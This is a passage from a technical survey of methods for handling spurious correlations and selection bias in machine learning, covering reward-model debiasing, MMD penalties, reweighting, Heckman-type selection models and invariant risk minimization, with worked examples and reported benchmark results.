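| Yelp | marginal | 97.2% | 97.7% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | conditional | 98.1% | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | none | 74.4% | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| IMDB | marginal | 87.9% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| IMDB | conditional | 60.6% | 57.6% | 6.2 |
| Amazon | none | 59.5% | 67.0% | 9.9 |
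| Amazon | marginal | 58.3% | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| Amazon | conditional | 84.2% | 82.4% | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty led to less bias than the marginal one for eight of the nine concepts, probably because of how the pairs are designed. Each review appears once with the answer "positive" and once with "negative". A reward model that simply follows the concept gives one answer a high score and the other a low score, whether or not the concept is present. Its scores therefore have the same distribution with and without the concept, so the marginal penalty is zero. The conditional penalty can detect this shortcut because the model gives the chosen answer a low score when a negative review mentions the concept.

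This explanation is incomplete because the marginal penalty also reduced the bias for all nine concepts. The paper describes the penalty as acting on the model's internal representation in one place and on its scores in another. A penalty on the representation could remove information about the concept that a penalty on the scores would leave in place.

On IMDB, the conditional penalty reduced accuracy by 14 to 16 percentage points compared with no penalty. Part of the apparent reduction in bias may come from this loss of accuracy, because a model that guesses at random has no bias. The penalty may have been too strong, as its weight was 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on the other two data sets.

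The marginal penalty did best in a test of discrimination, in which the models made decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. The average discrimination score was 0.121 with no penalty, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. Theory gives no clear prediction here, because the training conversations came from an existing data set and nobody knows how demographic terms and preferences became associated in it. The researchers also sorted the conversations into 60 demographic groups, and the conditional penalty has to split each group again into chosen and rejected answers, which makes its estimates noisier.

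### Training on counterfactual pairs

An MMD penalty covers only the features that a developer lists in advance. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead ask a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, then adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the training data.

For the first kind, the language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these attributes, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second kind, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the result a tie. Neither answer is any use for the new question, so a difference in score must come from something other than how well they answer it. The loss for a tie is

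−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when Δ = 0.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs. For a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly, accuracy rose from 81.22% to 87.84%. An earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons reached 82.54%. Most of the improvement came from harder categories. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1% on safety and from 85.9% to 94.4% on reasoning, but stayed just under 98% on ordinary chat. The gain does not seem to depend entirely on a powerful rewriting model. When Gemma-3-27B did the rewriting instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy was 85.15%, compared with 80.61% for ordinary training.

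Srivastava and colleagues also tried tied pairs that are closer to the counterfactual pairs X(z) and X(z′) than those made with unrelated questions. They rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping its own style, and labelled the two a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, which tests whether reward models cope with changes such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The researchers warn that the rewritten content never matches exactly, so a tie label can teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

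Their theoretical analysis avoids this problem by assuming that rewrites are perfect and that changing a causal attribute does not change any spurious one. They acknowledge that in practice a clearer answer may also be longer, and the tied pairs are meant to correct for this. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind Crome more than the rewriting procedure.

### Separating the representation

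Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, need neither labels for Z nor rewritten answers. They divide the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculate the reward from the first part alone. Three additions to the loss shape the division:

- A limit on how much information each part can carry.
- A reconstruction term, which requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.
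- An adversary, a small network that tries to predict people's preferences from the second part, while the rest of the model learns to make this impossible.

They also tested the MMD penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking*, so their paper is a partial check of that method by another group. As in the sycophancy experiment, they planted a phrase in 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right answer on test data from the same source as the training data and on four other data sets.

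| Reward model | Same source | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the planted phrase | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| Ordinary, with the planted phrase | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| MMD penalty, with the planted phrase | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| Divided representation, with the planted phrase | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The MMD penalty recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost because of the phrase, and the divided representation recovered all of it. Yang and colleagues also ran a test on mathematical problems, with length as the spurious feature. The standard deviation of the average reward between short and long answers was 0.09 with the MMD penalty and 0.03 with the divided representation. These comparisons support the finding that MMD penalties help, though the researchers who made them were proposing a rival method.

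It is not obvious why dividing the representation works. The planted phrase predicts which answer people preferred, so the ordinary loss rewards the model for keeping it in the first part, and the adversary drives it out of the second. In domain A of the coin example, the same objective would favor treating Z as causal. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be recovered under certain conditions, including enough variability in the data, but data collected by one selection rule may not meet them. Yet removing the adversary lowered accuracy in the planted-phrase test by 3.3 points on the same source and 4.0 points on the other data sets. Removing the limits on information lowered it much more, from 70.6% to 46.0% on the same source.

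Their experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict how well the language model trained with it will perform. On mathematical problems, a reward model that limits information without dividing it was only 1.8 points less accurate than an ordinary one. But the language model trained with it solved 48.0% of the problems, down from 66.9% before this training, largely because it often did not give a final answer in the required format. When the reward model used the divided representation, the language model solved 74.0%.

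Another way to avoid listing spurious features is to reward answers for fitting the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer alone, and uses the reconstruction error as an extra signal when training the reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. This result is not directly comparable with Crome's, because the two papers used different training data and their ordinary reward models had different accuracies.

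The decoder ranked an original answer above a version rewritten in another style in 87.7% of cases. It did no better than chance at distinguishing chosen from rejected answers, so it measures relevance and not overall quality. Relevance can also mislead, because a refusal to help with a dangerous request may look less relevant than a harmful answer. Lu and colleagues switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the recorded preference.

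An average score on RewardBench can hide that a reward model still relies on a spurious feature. For example, a preference for long answers helps whenever the better answer is longer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) therefore reports separate results for pairs in which the preferred answer has more of a feature and pairs in which it has less. Its method adjusts a trained reward model while it scores answers. This improved accuracy on the second group for features such as length and exclamation marks, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The paper notes that debiasing methods often improve accuracy on one group but reduce it on the other.

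## Reweighting the data or modelling the selection

The penalties described above constrain the predictor without changing the data. An analyst can instead reweight the data so that Y and Z become independent, or model how cases entered the sample and correct for that selection.

### Weights that remove the association

To make Y and Z independent in the training data, give each case with label y and spurious feature z the weight

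u(y, z) = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z),

where all three probabilities describe the training data. The combination (y, z) then has a total weight of P(y, z) u(y, z) = P(y) P(z), so Y and Z are independent, and each keeps its original distribution. For any predictor f, the weighted loss is

E[u(Y, Z) ℓ(f(X), Y)] = Σ P(y) P(z) E[ℓ(f(X), y) | Y = y, Z = z],

with the sum running over y and z. If P(X | Y, Z) stays the same across domains, this is the expected loss in the domain where Y and Z are independent. That domain also appeared in the proof that the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error.

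In domain A of the coin example, each combination with Y = Z makes up 45% of cases and gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. Each combination with Y ≠ Z makes up 5% and gets a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5. The predictor that follows Z is wrong on 10% of cases, but each of these has a weight of 5, so its weighted error is 50%. The predictor that follows a still has an error of 25%, so ordinary training on the weighted data selects it.

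The cost is a noisier estimate, because a few cases carry much of the weight. The effective sample size,

(Σᵢ uᵢ)² / Σᵢ uᵢ²,

is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. In domain A the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so the effective size is 1/2.78 = 36% of the actual one. If Z matched the label in 99% of cases instead of 90%, it would be 4%. If Z always matched the label, two combinations would be missing and no weights could restore them.

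The weights u(y, z) remove any association between Y and Z, including one that exists in the population. An analyst who knows the selection rule can instead weight each case by the inverse of its probability of inclusion, which recovers the population distribution. In domain A both methods give the same weights, because Y and Z are independent in the population. If horror films were worse on average in the population, inverse-inclusion weights would preserve that difference, while u(y, z) would remove it.

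The weights also do not enforce counterfactual invariance. In the earlier example, reviewers write "terrifying" exactly when they like a horror film. The best predictor on the weighted data uses that word, even though changing the genre would change its prediction. Weighting leads to an invariant predictor only when the association is purely spurious.

### Why add a penalty to the weights

Makar and colleagues combine the weights with an MMD penalty. They minimise

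Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α × MMD²,

where the MMD compares the weighted distributions of the network's internal representation for Z = 0 and Z = 1. This is a marginal penalty, which was the wrong one for domain A before weighting. After weighting it is the right one, because the predictor that follows a then gives a positive label to half of the cases for either value of Z. With the MMD of the predictions as the penalty, and the same kernel as before, the coin example gives the following values.

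| Predictor | Weighted error | Weighted marginal MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Z | 50% | 1 |
| Follows a | 25% | 0 |
| Outputs 1 when a = Z | 50% | 0 |
| Constant | 50% | 0 |

The predictor that follows a now has the lowest total for every α, including zero. Without weights, the marginal penalty selected it only for a limited range of α. Makar and colleagues generalize this to linear models, proving that when Y and Z are associated, a strict limit on the unweighted MMD excludes the best invariant predictor.

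With unlimited data, the weights alone would therefore be enough. The penalty helps when data are limited, because it rules out predictors that use Z even when the training examples don't refute them. Makar and colleagues divide the gap between the weighted training error and the error in a new domain into two parts. One is the difference in error between the new domain and the domain where Y and Z are independent, which is less than 2τ under the conditions given earlier if the MMD is at most τ. The other comes from having only n training cases.

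For the second part, they study linear classifiers whose coefficient vector has length at most A. Let Δ be the difference between the average inputs for the two values of Z. Split each input into a part along Δ, with length at most B⊥, and a remainder with length at most B∥. The capacity of the classifiers to fit random noise is then at most

A √(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n without the penalty, and

(A B∥ + τ B⊥/‖Δ‖) / √n with it.

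If B∥ = 3, B⊥ = 4 and τ = 0, the limit falls from 5A/√n to 3A/√n, a reduction that would otherwise take 2.8 times as many examples. The benefit is largest when Z changes much of the input, as when the background fills most of a photograph. However, weighting reduces the effective sample size, which increases the main term of their full bound.

A marginal penalty also works better with small batches, because it does not split them by label. In tests with batches of 16 examples, the weighted method was far more accurate than the conditional penalty.

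To choose the strength of the penalty, Makar and colleagues discard every model whose weighted MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then take the most accurate of the rest. This requires no data from a new domain. However, they test significance on only five subsets of the data, so a model with a moderate dependence on Z could pass.

The method still depends on the causal structure. Makar and colleagues write that their results extend beyond anti-causal data if the association is purely spurious. This is true when selection on Y and Z causes the association, but the confounded coins are a counterexample when confounding causes it. In that example, a and Z are independent before weighting. After weighting, cases with a = 1 carry one-third of the weight when Z = 1 and two-thirds when Z = 0. The weighting has made a and Z dependent, so the penalty would discourage the predictor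 from using the feature it should use.

### Bird photographs and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues tested images of gulls and warblers pasted onto backgrounds of water and land, as in the Waterbirds data. In training, the background matched the type of bird in 90% of images. Over 20 simulations, the weighted MMD penalty did best, especially where the association between bird and background in the test data differed most from that in training. Weighting alone did best among the methods without an MMD penalty. The unweighted marginal penalty gave stable but poor predictions.

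The penalty also helped when bird and background were independent in training, as the theory of limited data predicts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers put back background images they had excluded for being hard to recognise, such as lakes that mostly reflected trees.

The medical test used CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and sex as Z. The researchers sampled the training data so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Since 30% of all patients had pneumonia, the formula gives a woman without pneumonia a weight of 7. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

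| Training method | Same association as in training | No association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Adding the penalty to the weights improved the result under the new association by 0.06 and barely lowered it under the old one. The comparison with ordinary training is less reliable. A network trained without constraints should do well when the test data resemble the training data, yet it scored 0.15 below the weighted network. Its standard error was 0.06 over only five simulations, so some runs probably trained badly.

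### Selection that no recorded variable explains

Weights can correct only for variables the analyst has recorded. A bank, for example, sees repayments only for the loans it grants. Suppose a loan officer approves an applicant with a poor credit record because of a reassuring interview. Few applicants with poor records are approved, so an analyst who weights by the inverse chance of inclusion will count this one heavily and conclude that people with poor records are safer than they are.

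Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, simulated this problem with an unrecorded influence on inclusion that had a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in the outcome. For inputs that rarely entered the sample, 90% prediction intervals from an ordinary ensemble of neural networks contained the outcome 64.4% of the time. With weights based on the exact inclusion probabilities given the recorded variables, the figure fell to 43.1%. With a version of Heckman's correction, it was 88.9%. The simulation suited the correction, since the noise had the normal distribution that Heckman assumed.

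Kahng, Do and Zhong (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Heckman-Type Selection Models*, apply this idea to several domains. They treat each domain as a non-random sample of one population and model the outcome jointly with inclusion in each domain. For a continuous label, a Heckman-type model for domain e has the form

Y = f(X) + ε,

Sₑ = 1 if gₑ(X) + ηₑ > 0, and 0 otherwise,

where ε and ηₑ are jointly normal with correlation ρₑ, ε has standard deviation σ, and ηₑ has variance 1. The function f describes the population, and each domain has its own gₑ and ρₑ. Within domain e,

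E[Y | X, Sₑ = 1] = f(X) + ρₑ σ λ(gₑ(X)), with λ = φ/Φ,

the same ratio of the normal density to the cumulative distribution as in Heckman's wage regression. A predictor fitted to domain e alone learns the whole right-hand side. The joint model separates the two terms and uses only f for prediction.

One can fit the model by maximum likelihood. A case outside the domain contributes log Φ(−gₑ(x)). A case inside contributes the log density of its residual plus

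log Φ((gₑ(x) + ρₑ r) / √(1 − ρₑ²)), with r = (y − f(x))/σ,

which is the log of its chance of inclusion given that residual. Like Heckman's original model, this one needs data on excluded cases, here the inputs of cases outside the domain. Cases from the other domains can supply them if together they represent the population reasonably well.

Kahng and colleagues developed versions of their approach for continuous, binary and multi-class labels. They proved that, under certain conditions, it can have a lower error in the population than minimising the average training error. They also reported that it compared well with well-known methods in simulations and on benchmark data sets.

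A single correlation per domain can't represent every selection rule. In the coin example, domain A's rule raises the chance of a positive label when Z = 1, by 21 percentage points if a = 1 and by 50 if a = 0. When Z = 0, it lowers that chance by 50 points if a = 1 and by 21 if a = 0. The term ρₑσλ can't represent this change in direction, because λ is always positive and the term therefore has the same sign for every input in a domain. The model would fit better if a positive label made inclusion more likely whatever the input, as each disease does in Berkson's hospital. For domain A, the analyst would have to let the correlation depend on Z, which requires recording Z.

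### When no variable affects inclusion alone

The correction works best with a variable that affects inclusion but not the outcome. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) explains that, without such a variable, the correction term λ depends on the same features as the outcome equation and is nearly linear over a wide range. For example, λ(−2) = 2.37, λ(−1) = 1.53 and λ(0) = 0.80, while a straight line from the first value to the last would give 1.59 at −1. A linear regression can therefore hardly distinguish the effect of the features from the effect of selection, and small changes in the data can greatly alter the estimates.

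A neural network makes this worse, because f can approximate λ even where λ is curved. When Howe removed the variable that affected only inclusion, the estimated correlation fell to 0.14, although the true value was still 0.9. Predictions for inputs that rarely entered the sample were off by 0.58 on average, more than the standard deviation of the noise. Checking only how often the intervals contained the outcome would not reveal the failure, because they still did so 84.7% of the time, but only because the networks' predictions differed enough to make the intervals wide.

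Howe also fitted Heckman's model to published benchmark scores, which researchers report for some data sets and not others. No variable in the data affected whether a score was reported without also affecting the score itself, and in 8 of 13 fits the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. In other applications, the site, sensor or batch that supplied a case might serve as such a variable. It must have no connection to the label except through selection, which is doubtful if, say, one hospital treats sicker patients.

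Mai and Wu's method, Heckman-FA, chooses the outcome features automatically. It starts from the features that predict inclusion and searches for a subset that predicts the outcome well, while keeping the estimated correlation within a range the user considers plausible. K features have 2^K − 1 possible subsets, so the method learns a probability for each feature instead of trying every subset. However, it measures fit on the included cases, where selection has distorted the relationship between features and outcome, so a good fit can't prove that an omitted feature has no effect on the outcome.

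### Balanced batches from inferred features

If nobody has recorded Z, an algorithm can try to infer it. In *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2023) fit a latent-variable model to data from several domains, then use it to choose training batches in which the spurious features no longer predict the label. Like the weights u(y, z), this imitates data from a domain without the association. They argue that the best classifier for the balanced data has the lowest worst-case error over a sufficiently diverse set of domains, and prove that the latent-variable model is identifiable given enough training domains.

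Several domains are needed because a single one may not show which features to balance. In domain A, both a and Z predict the label, so balancing either one leaves a predictor that follows the other. Domain B shows that Z is the one to balance, since a matches the label as often there as in domain A and Z does not.

Wang and colleagues reported that their method outperformed 20 others on DomainBed, a benchmark for prediction in new domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, had compared nine methods on seven data sets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of them. Beating ordinary training on DomainBed is therefore an achievement, but the rankings also reflect how well researchers tuned each method.

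### An upper limit on the error in the population

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and estimate how badly selection might affect it. They divide the variables that drive selection into known ones, K, which the analyst can observe in the population, and hidden ones, H, which appear only in the sample. For a model f and a non-negative loss, the expected loss in the population is at most

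E[w(K) m(X, Y, K) ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 1],

where

w(K) = P(K) / P(K | S = 1),

m(X, Y, K) = max_h P(X, Y | K, H = h, S = 1) / P(X, Y | K, S = 1).

The first factor is an ordinary weight for the known variables. To illustrate the second factor, m, suppose that disability is the hidden variable and that, within an age group, a combination of inputs and diagnosis makes up 2% of the sample, 5% of the disabled patients and a smaller share of the others. Then m is 5/2 = 2.5, as though everyone of that age in the population were disabled.

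The proof uses the fact that an average cannot exceed the largest of the values being averaged. In the population, P(X, Y | K) is an average of P(X, Y | K, H = h) over the values of H. The weights in this average are unknown, so Liu and colleagues replace the average with the largest value of P(X, Y | K, H = h). They can calculate that value from the sample because they assume that, given K and H, inclusion is independent of the inputs and the label. They also assume that every combination in the population can occur in the sample.

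The method needs population data on at least one selection variable, such as age or income from a census, and the mean and variance of every other candidate variable. It finds the hidden variables by searching for a selection rule under which the reweighted sample matches those means and variances. The search excludes the label and the model's inputs.

In the simulations with All of Us records, the limit exceeded the true log loss by 0.06 on average and by less than 0.17 in 95% of cases. On fully artificial data, it held in 90% of tests, compared with 50% or less for the alternatives. The weights in the All of Us tests were very uneven, with an average design effect of 26.3, which corresponds to an effective sample size of about 4% of the actual size. With small samples or strong selection, some combinations may be missing and the limit can fall below the true error.

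Liu and colleagues also applied the method to hospital deaths in MIMIC-IV, and it predicted that the error would rise outside the hospital. Earlier studies of single hospitals make this plausible, but Liu and colleagues had no population data on the outcome to check the figure against.

### What each method must know

The methods need different information, so the best choice depends largely on what the analyst has recorded and knows about the selection.

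| Method | Label for Z | Knowledge of how cases entered | Data from outside the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights u(y, z), with or without MMD | yes | inclusion depends only on Y and Z | none |
| Inverse-inclusion weights | only if Z affects inclusion | each case's chance of inclusion | none if the rule is known |
| Heckman-type model | no | the form of the inclusion model, and preferably a variable that affects inclusion alone | inputs of excluded cases |
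| Causal balancing | no | which causal mechanisms stay the same | several training domains |
| Liu and colleagues' limit | no | some of the variables that drive selection | their joint distribution, and means and variances of the others |
| Counterfactual invariance through a penalty | yes | the causal direction and, for causal data, whether selection or confounding is at work | none |

For anti-causal data with a recorded Z, the weights and the conditional penalty require nearly the same information, so the choice between them depends mostly on statistical considerations. For confounded causal data, the unweighted marginal penalty is correct, and adding the weights does harm.

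Heckman-type models and inverse-inclusion weights are used to estimate relationships in the whole population, where Z may really predict the label. If reviewers everywhere rated horror films lower, a predictor trained with either method could still use genre. Both methods therefore suit an analyst who wants accurate predictions for the population, but not one who wants genre to have no influence.

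Knowing the selection rule can also let an analyst correct for selection that counterfactual invariance cannot handle. The second website in the earlier example republished reviews according to whether their wording and genre indicated different labels. An analyst who knew that rule could weight the republished reviews by 1/0.9 or 1/0.1 to recover domain A, then apply u(y, z) to remove the association between verdict and genre. An analyst who had only the republished reviews and labels for Z could not undo the filter with either u(y, z) or an independence penalty.

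## Several domains but no label for the spurious feature

The independence penalties and the weights u(y, z) need a label for Z, but developers often don't know which features are spurious. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, give the example of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the eye, from photographs of patients' retinas. Its accuracy differed between 11 clinics in Thailand, possibly because of the room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. A developer who doesn't know about these influences can't label them, but does know each photograph's domain E, which is the clinic it came from.

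Causal balancing and some Heckman-type models also work without a label for Z, by rebalancing the training batches or modelling how cases entered each domain. The methods in this section instead look for a pattern that is the same in every domain.

### Domains that differ in a hidden common cause

In Wang and Veitch's framework, Z influences the input but not the label, and an unrecorded U influences both Z and Y. For example, nurses may leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight. Only the distribution of U differs between domains:

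P_e(X, Y) = Σ P₀(X, Y, z | u) P_e(u),

where the sum runs over u and z, and P₀ is the same everywhere. U also must not confound the relationship between X_Z^⊥, the part of the input that Z does not affect, and the label. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal graphs meet these conditions. Each implies a different independence for an invariant representation φ(X).

| Family | Main path | Example | Independence |
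|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | U → Y → X_Z^⊥ | Retinopathy damages the blood vessels in the photograph | φ(X) ⊥ E given Y |
| Confounded outcome | U → Y ← X_Z^⊥ | Readers vote on product reviews, and upbeat readers and writers prefer certain products | φ(X) ⊥ E |
| Confounded descendant | U → X_Z^⊥ → Y | Some medical tests measure causes of a disease and others measure its effects | Y ⊥ E given φ(X) |

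These independences follow from the blocking rules, because E affects the other variables only through U. In the anti-causal family, conditioning on Y blocks the chain from U to X_Z^⊥. In the confounded-outcome family, Y is a collider, so it blocks the path unless we condition on it. In the confounded-descendant family, X_Z^⊥ lies between U and Y, so conditioning on X_Z^⊥ separates the label from the domain.

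Wang and Veitch claim that the third independence holds for every invariant representation, which is too strong. A constant representation is invariant, but Y still depends on E after conditioning on it whenever the share of positive labels differs between domains. The independence does hold for X_Z^⊥ and for any function of it that keeps all its information about the label.

### Why the domain is not the spurious feature

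Wang and Veitch warn that the first two conditions are misleadingly similar to the signatures for a recorded Z, with E in place of Z. Comparing domains can reveal only features whose association with the label changes from one domain to another.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with photographs of cats and dogs that carry the photographer's signature. In both training domains, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. A photographer named Irma took 90% of the cat pictures in one domain but only 10% in the other. Comparing the domains therefore shows that the signature is unreliable, but it doesn't expose a classifier that relies on the background, which works equally well in both. That classifier would fail in a domain where the cats are on grass. Background labels would have exposed the problem even with a single domain.

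A good predictor can also pass the test on E and fail the test on Z. Wang and Veitch's anti-causal graphs allow X_Z^⊥ to influence Z, as it would if nurses used brighter light for eyes with visible damage. A predictor based on that damage would then depend on the lighting even among patients with the same diagnosis. Its distribution given the diagnosis would still be the same in every clinic, so φ(X) ⊥ E | Y would hold.

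### Where selection fits

Wang and Veitch do not include a selection variable, but anti-causal data with selection on Y and Z can be redescribed to fit their framework. Such selection leaves P(X | Y, Z) unchanged and changes only how common each combination of Y and Z is. We can therefore let U be the pair (Y, Z), as though someone first drew a verdict and a genre, and a reviewer then wrote a matching text. Domains A and B of the coin example then differ only in the distribution of U. Because U affects X_Z^⊥ only through Y, the anti-causal condition, φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, applies.

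This does not work when the input causes the label, because selection on the label also changes the distribution of its causes. Suppose half of all product reviews cover a useful topic (a = 1), and helpfulness votes match the topic 75% of the time. A website keeps 80% of the helpful reviews and 20% of the others.

| | All reviews | Reviews on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are helpful | 50% | 80% |
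| Share with a = 1 | 50% | 65% |
| Share helpful, among those with a = 1 | 75% | 92% |
| Share with a = 1, among the helpful | 75% | 75% |

The second row violates φ(X) ⊥ E, and the third violates Y ⊥ E | φ(X). U could reproduce both changes only by influencing the topic and the votes separately, which is the confounding that Wang and Veitch exclude.

The last row shows that φ(X) ⊥ E | Y still holds. If the association between votes and sentiment is purely spurious, the whole unaffected part is independent of E given Y, because Y blocks its path to S. The conditional comparison therefore suits selection in both the causal and anti-causal directions, but in the causal direction this follows from the selection graph, not from Wang and Veitch's theorem.

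### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method that uses domain labels. In its opening example of selection bias, most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a network learns to classify the landscape. If 80% of the cows are on pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the landscape is an unreliable cue.

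Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a representation φ and a classifier w to minimise the total error, subject to w being the best classifier for φ in each training domain. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means the expected label given φ(X) must be the same in each of these domains. With a binary label, the condition is Y ⊥ E | φ(X), which is the independence condition for the confounded-descendant family.

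Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,  X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

A regression on both inputs gives X₁ a coefficient of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 in one domain and 20 in another, the coefficients change from 0.09 and 0.91 to 0.05 and 0.95. A regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both domains, so IRM selects it.

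The exact condition is hard to impose because checking it requires finding the best classifier in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty. They multiply the model's output f by a number w and minimise

Σₑ [Rᵉ(f) + λ (dRᵉ(w · f)/dw at w = 1)²],

where Rᵉ is the expected loss in domain e. If the derivative is not zero in some domain, rescaling the output would lower the loss there, so f is not the best use of its own information. This check is weaker than the full condition because it considers only rescaling. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the penalised version can fail even on variants of the experiment that Arjovsky and colleagues used to demonstrate it.

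That experiment uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The researchers labelled digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and the rest as 1, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Shape corresponds to a in the coin example, and colour to Z.

| Training method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
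|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM performs almost as well as a network given no colour information. However, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, point out that the experiment used the test domain to choose the model's settings. They cite a finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that most of the gains on coloured digits disappear when the test domain is not used this way.

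### When the share of positive labels differs

The researchers generated the colours from the labels, so *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) calls the original experiment anti-causal. IRM's condition is generally the wrong one for anti-causal data. It worked here because half of the labels are positive in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues note this when they say that methods matching the distribution of features given the label could also solve the task.

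When positive labels make up 50% of one domain and 80% of the other, the chance of a positive label given the coin feature a = 1 is 75% in the first domain and 92% in the second. No single classifier based on a is optimal in both domains, so IRM excludes the feature that an invariant predictor should use.

Wang and Veitch correct this by giving each case in domain e the weight P₀(y)/P_e(y), where P₀(Y) is a reference distribution of labels. In the domain with 80% positive labels, weighting the two labels equally brings the 92% back to 75%. They prove that this rebalanced condition holds for every representation with φ(X) ⊥ E | Y.

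They tested both versions on a simplified form of the coloured digits, with binary shape and colour. Shape matched the label in 75% of cases. Colour matched it in 80% to 95% of cases in the four training domains and in 10% in the test domain. The share of positive labels also varied. In one test the label caused the shape, and in the other the shape caused the label. The table shows the log odds of a positive label that each trained model assigned.

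| Shape and colour indicate | Label causes shape: IRM | Label causes shape: rebalanced | Shape causes label: IRM | Shape causes label: rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, positive | 2.53 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0 |
| positive, negative | −0.93 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 0 |
| negative, positive | −0.08 | −1.11 | −1.1 | 0 |
| negative, negative | −3.19 | −1.03 | −1.1 | 0 |

The ideal predictor ignores colour and gives log odds of log 3, or about 1.10, in favour of the label the shape indicates. When the label causes the shape, IRM predicts a positive label only if both cues are positive, so it is right in 42.5% of test cases. The rebalanced version is right in 75%.

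When the shape causes the label, IRM succeeds and the rebalanced version learns nothing. The share of positive labels varies because the shapes vary, and P(Y | shape) is already stable across domains. Rebalancing the labels makes it unstable. After weighting, shape matches the label in 61% of cases in two training domains and 72% in the other two. Rebalancing thus changes which causal structure the method assumes. Wang and Veitch say that users of IRM routinely rebalance labels, often without reporting it.

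For the confounded-outcome family, neither version has a general guarantee unless the hidden cause affects the label additively, as in the transfer theorem.

### Augmenting the data in every possible way

Wang and Veitch also study data augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of the training inputs. They call an alteration t label-preserving if it has the same effect as a change of Z alone, so that for every X(z) there is some z′ with t(X(z)) = X(z′). Suppose a developer has enough such alterations to produce every version X(z′) of every input. Training then recovers the best counterfactually invariant predictor in all three families if it requires

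φ(X) = φ(t(X)) for every t.

This requirement restates the definition of counterfactual invariance in terms of alterations, so the causal graph does not matter. The argument also does not depend on why Y and Z are associated, so it covers selection in the causal direction as well.

Adding the altered copies to the training set without requiring equal representations works only if the association is purely spurious. In the coin example, the copies contain both values of Z for each value of a, so Z no longer predicts the label and a model trained in the ordinary way relies on a. But the word "terrifying" from the earlier example still appears only in positive reviews among the copies, so a model trained this way continues to use it. Requiring equal representations prevents this, because each positive review with the word has a version without it.

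Producing every version is rarely possible, particularly when nobody knows what Z is. Changing the brightness of retinal photographs can make a model less sensitive to lighting, but not to the effects of eye drops. An alteration may also change the label. Wang and Veitch mention that recolouring a bird can turn it into another species, and Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, give the example of recolouring a traffic light.

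### Early tests with biased sampling

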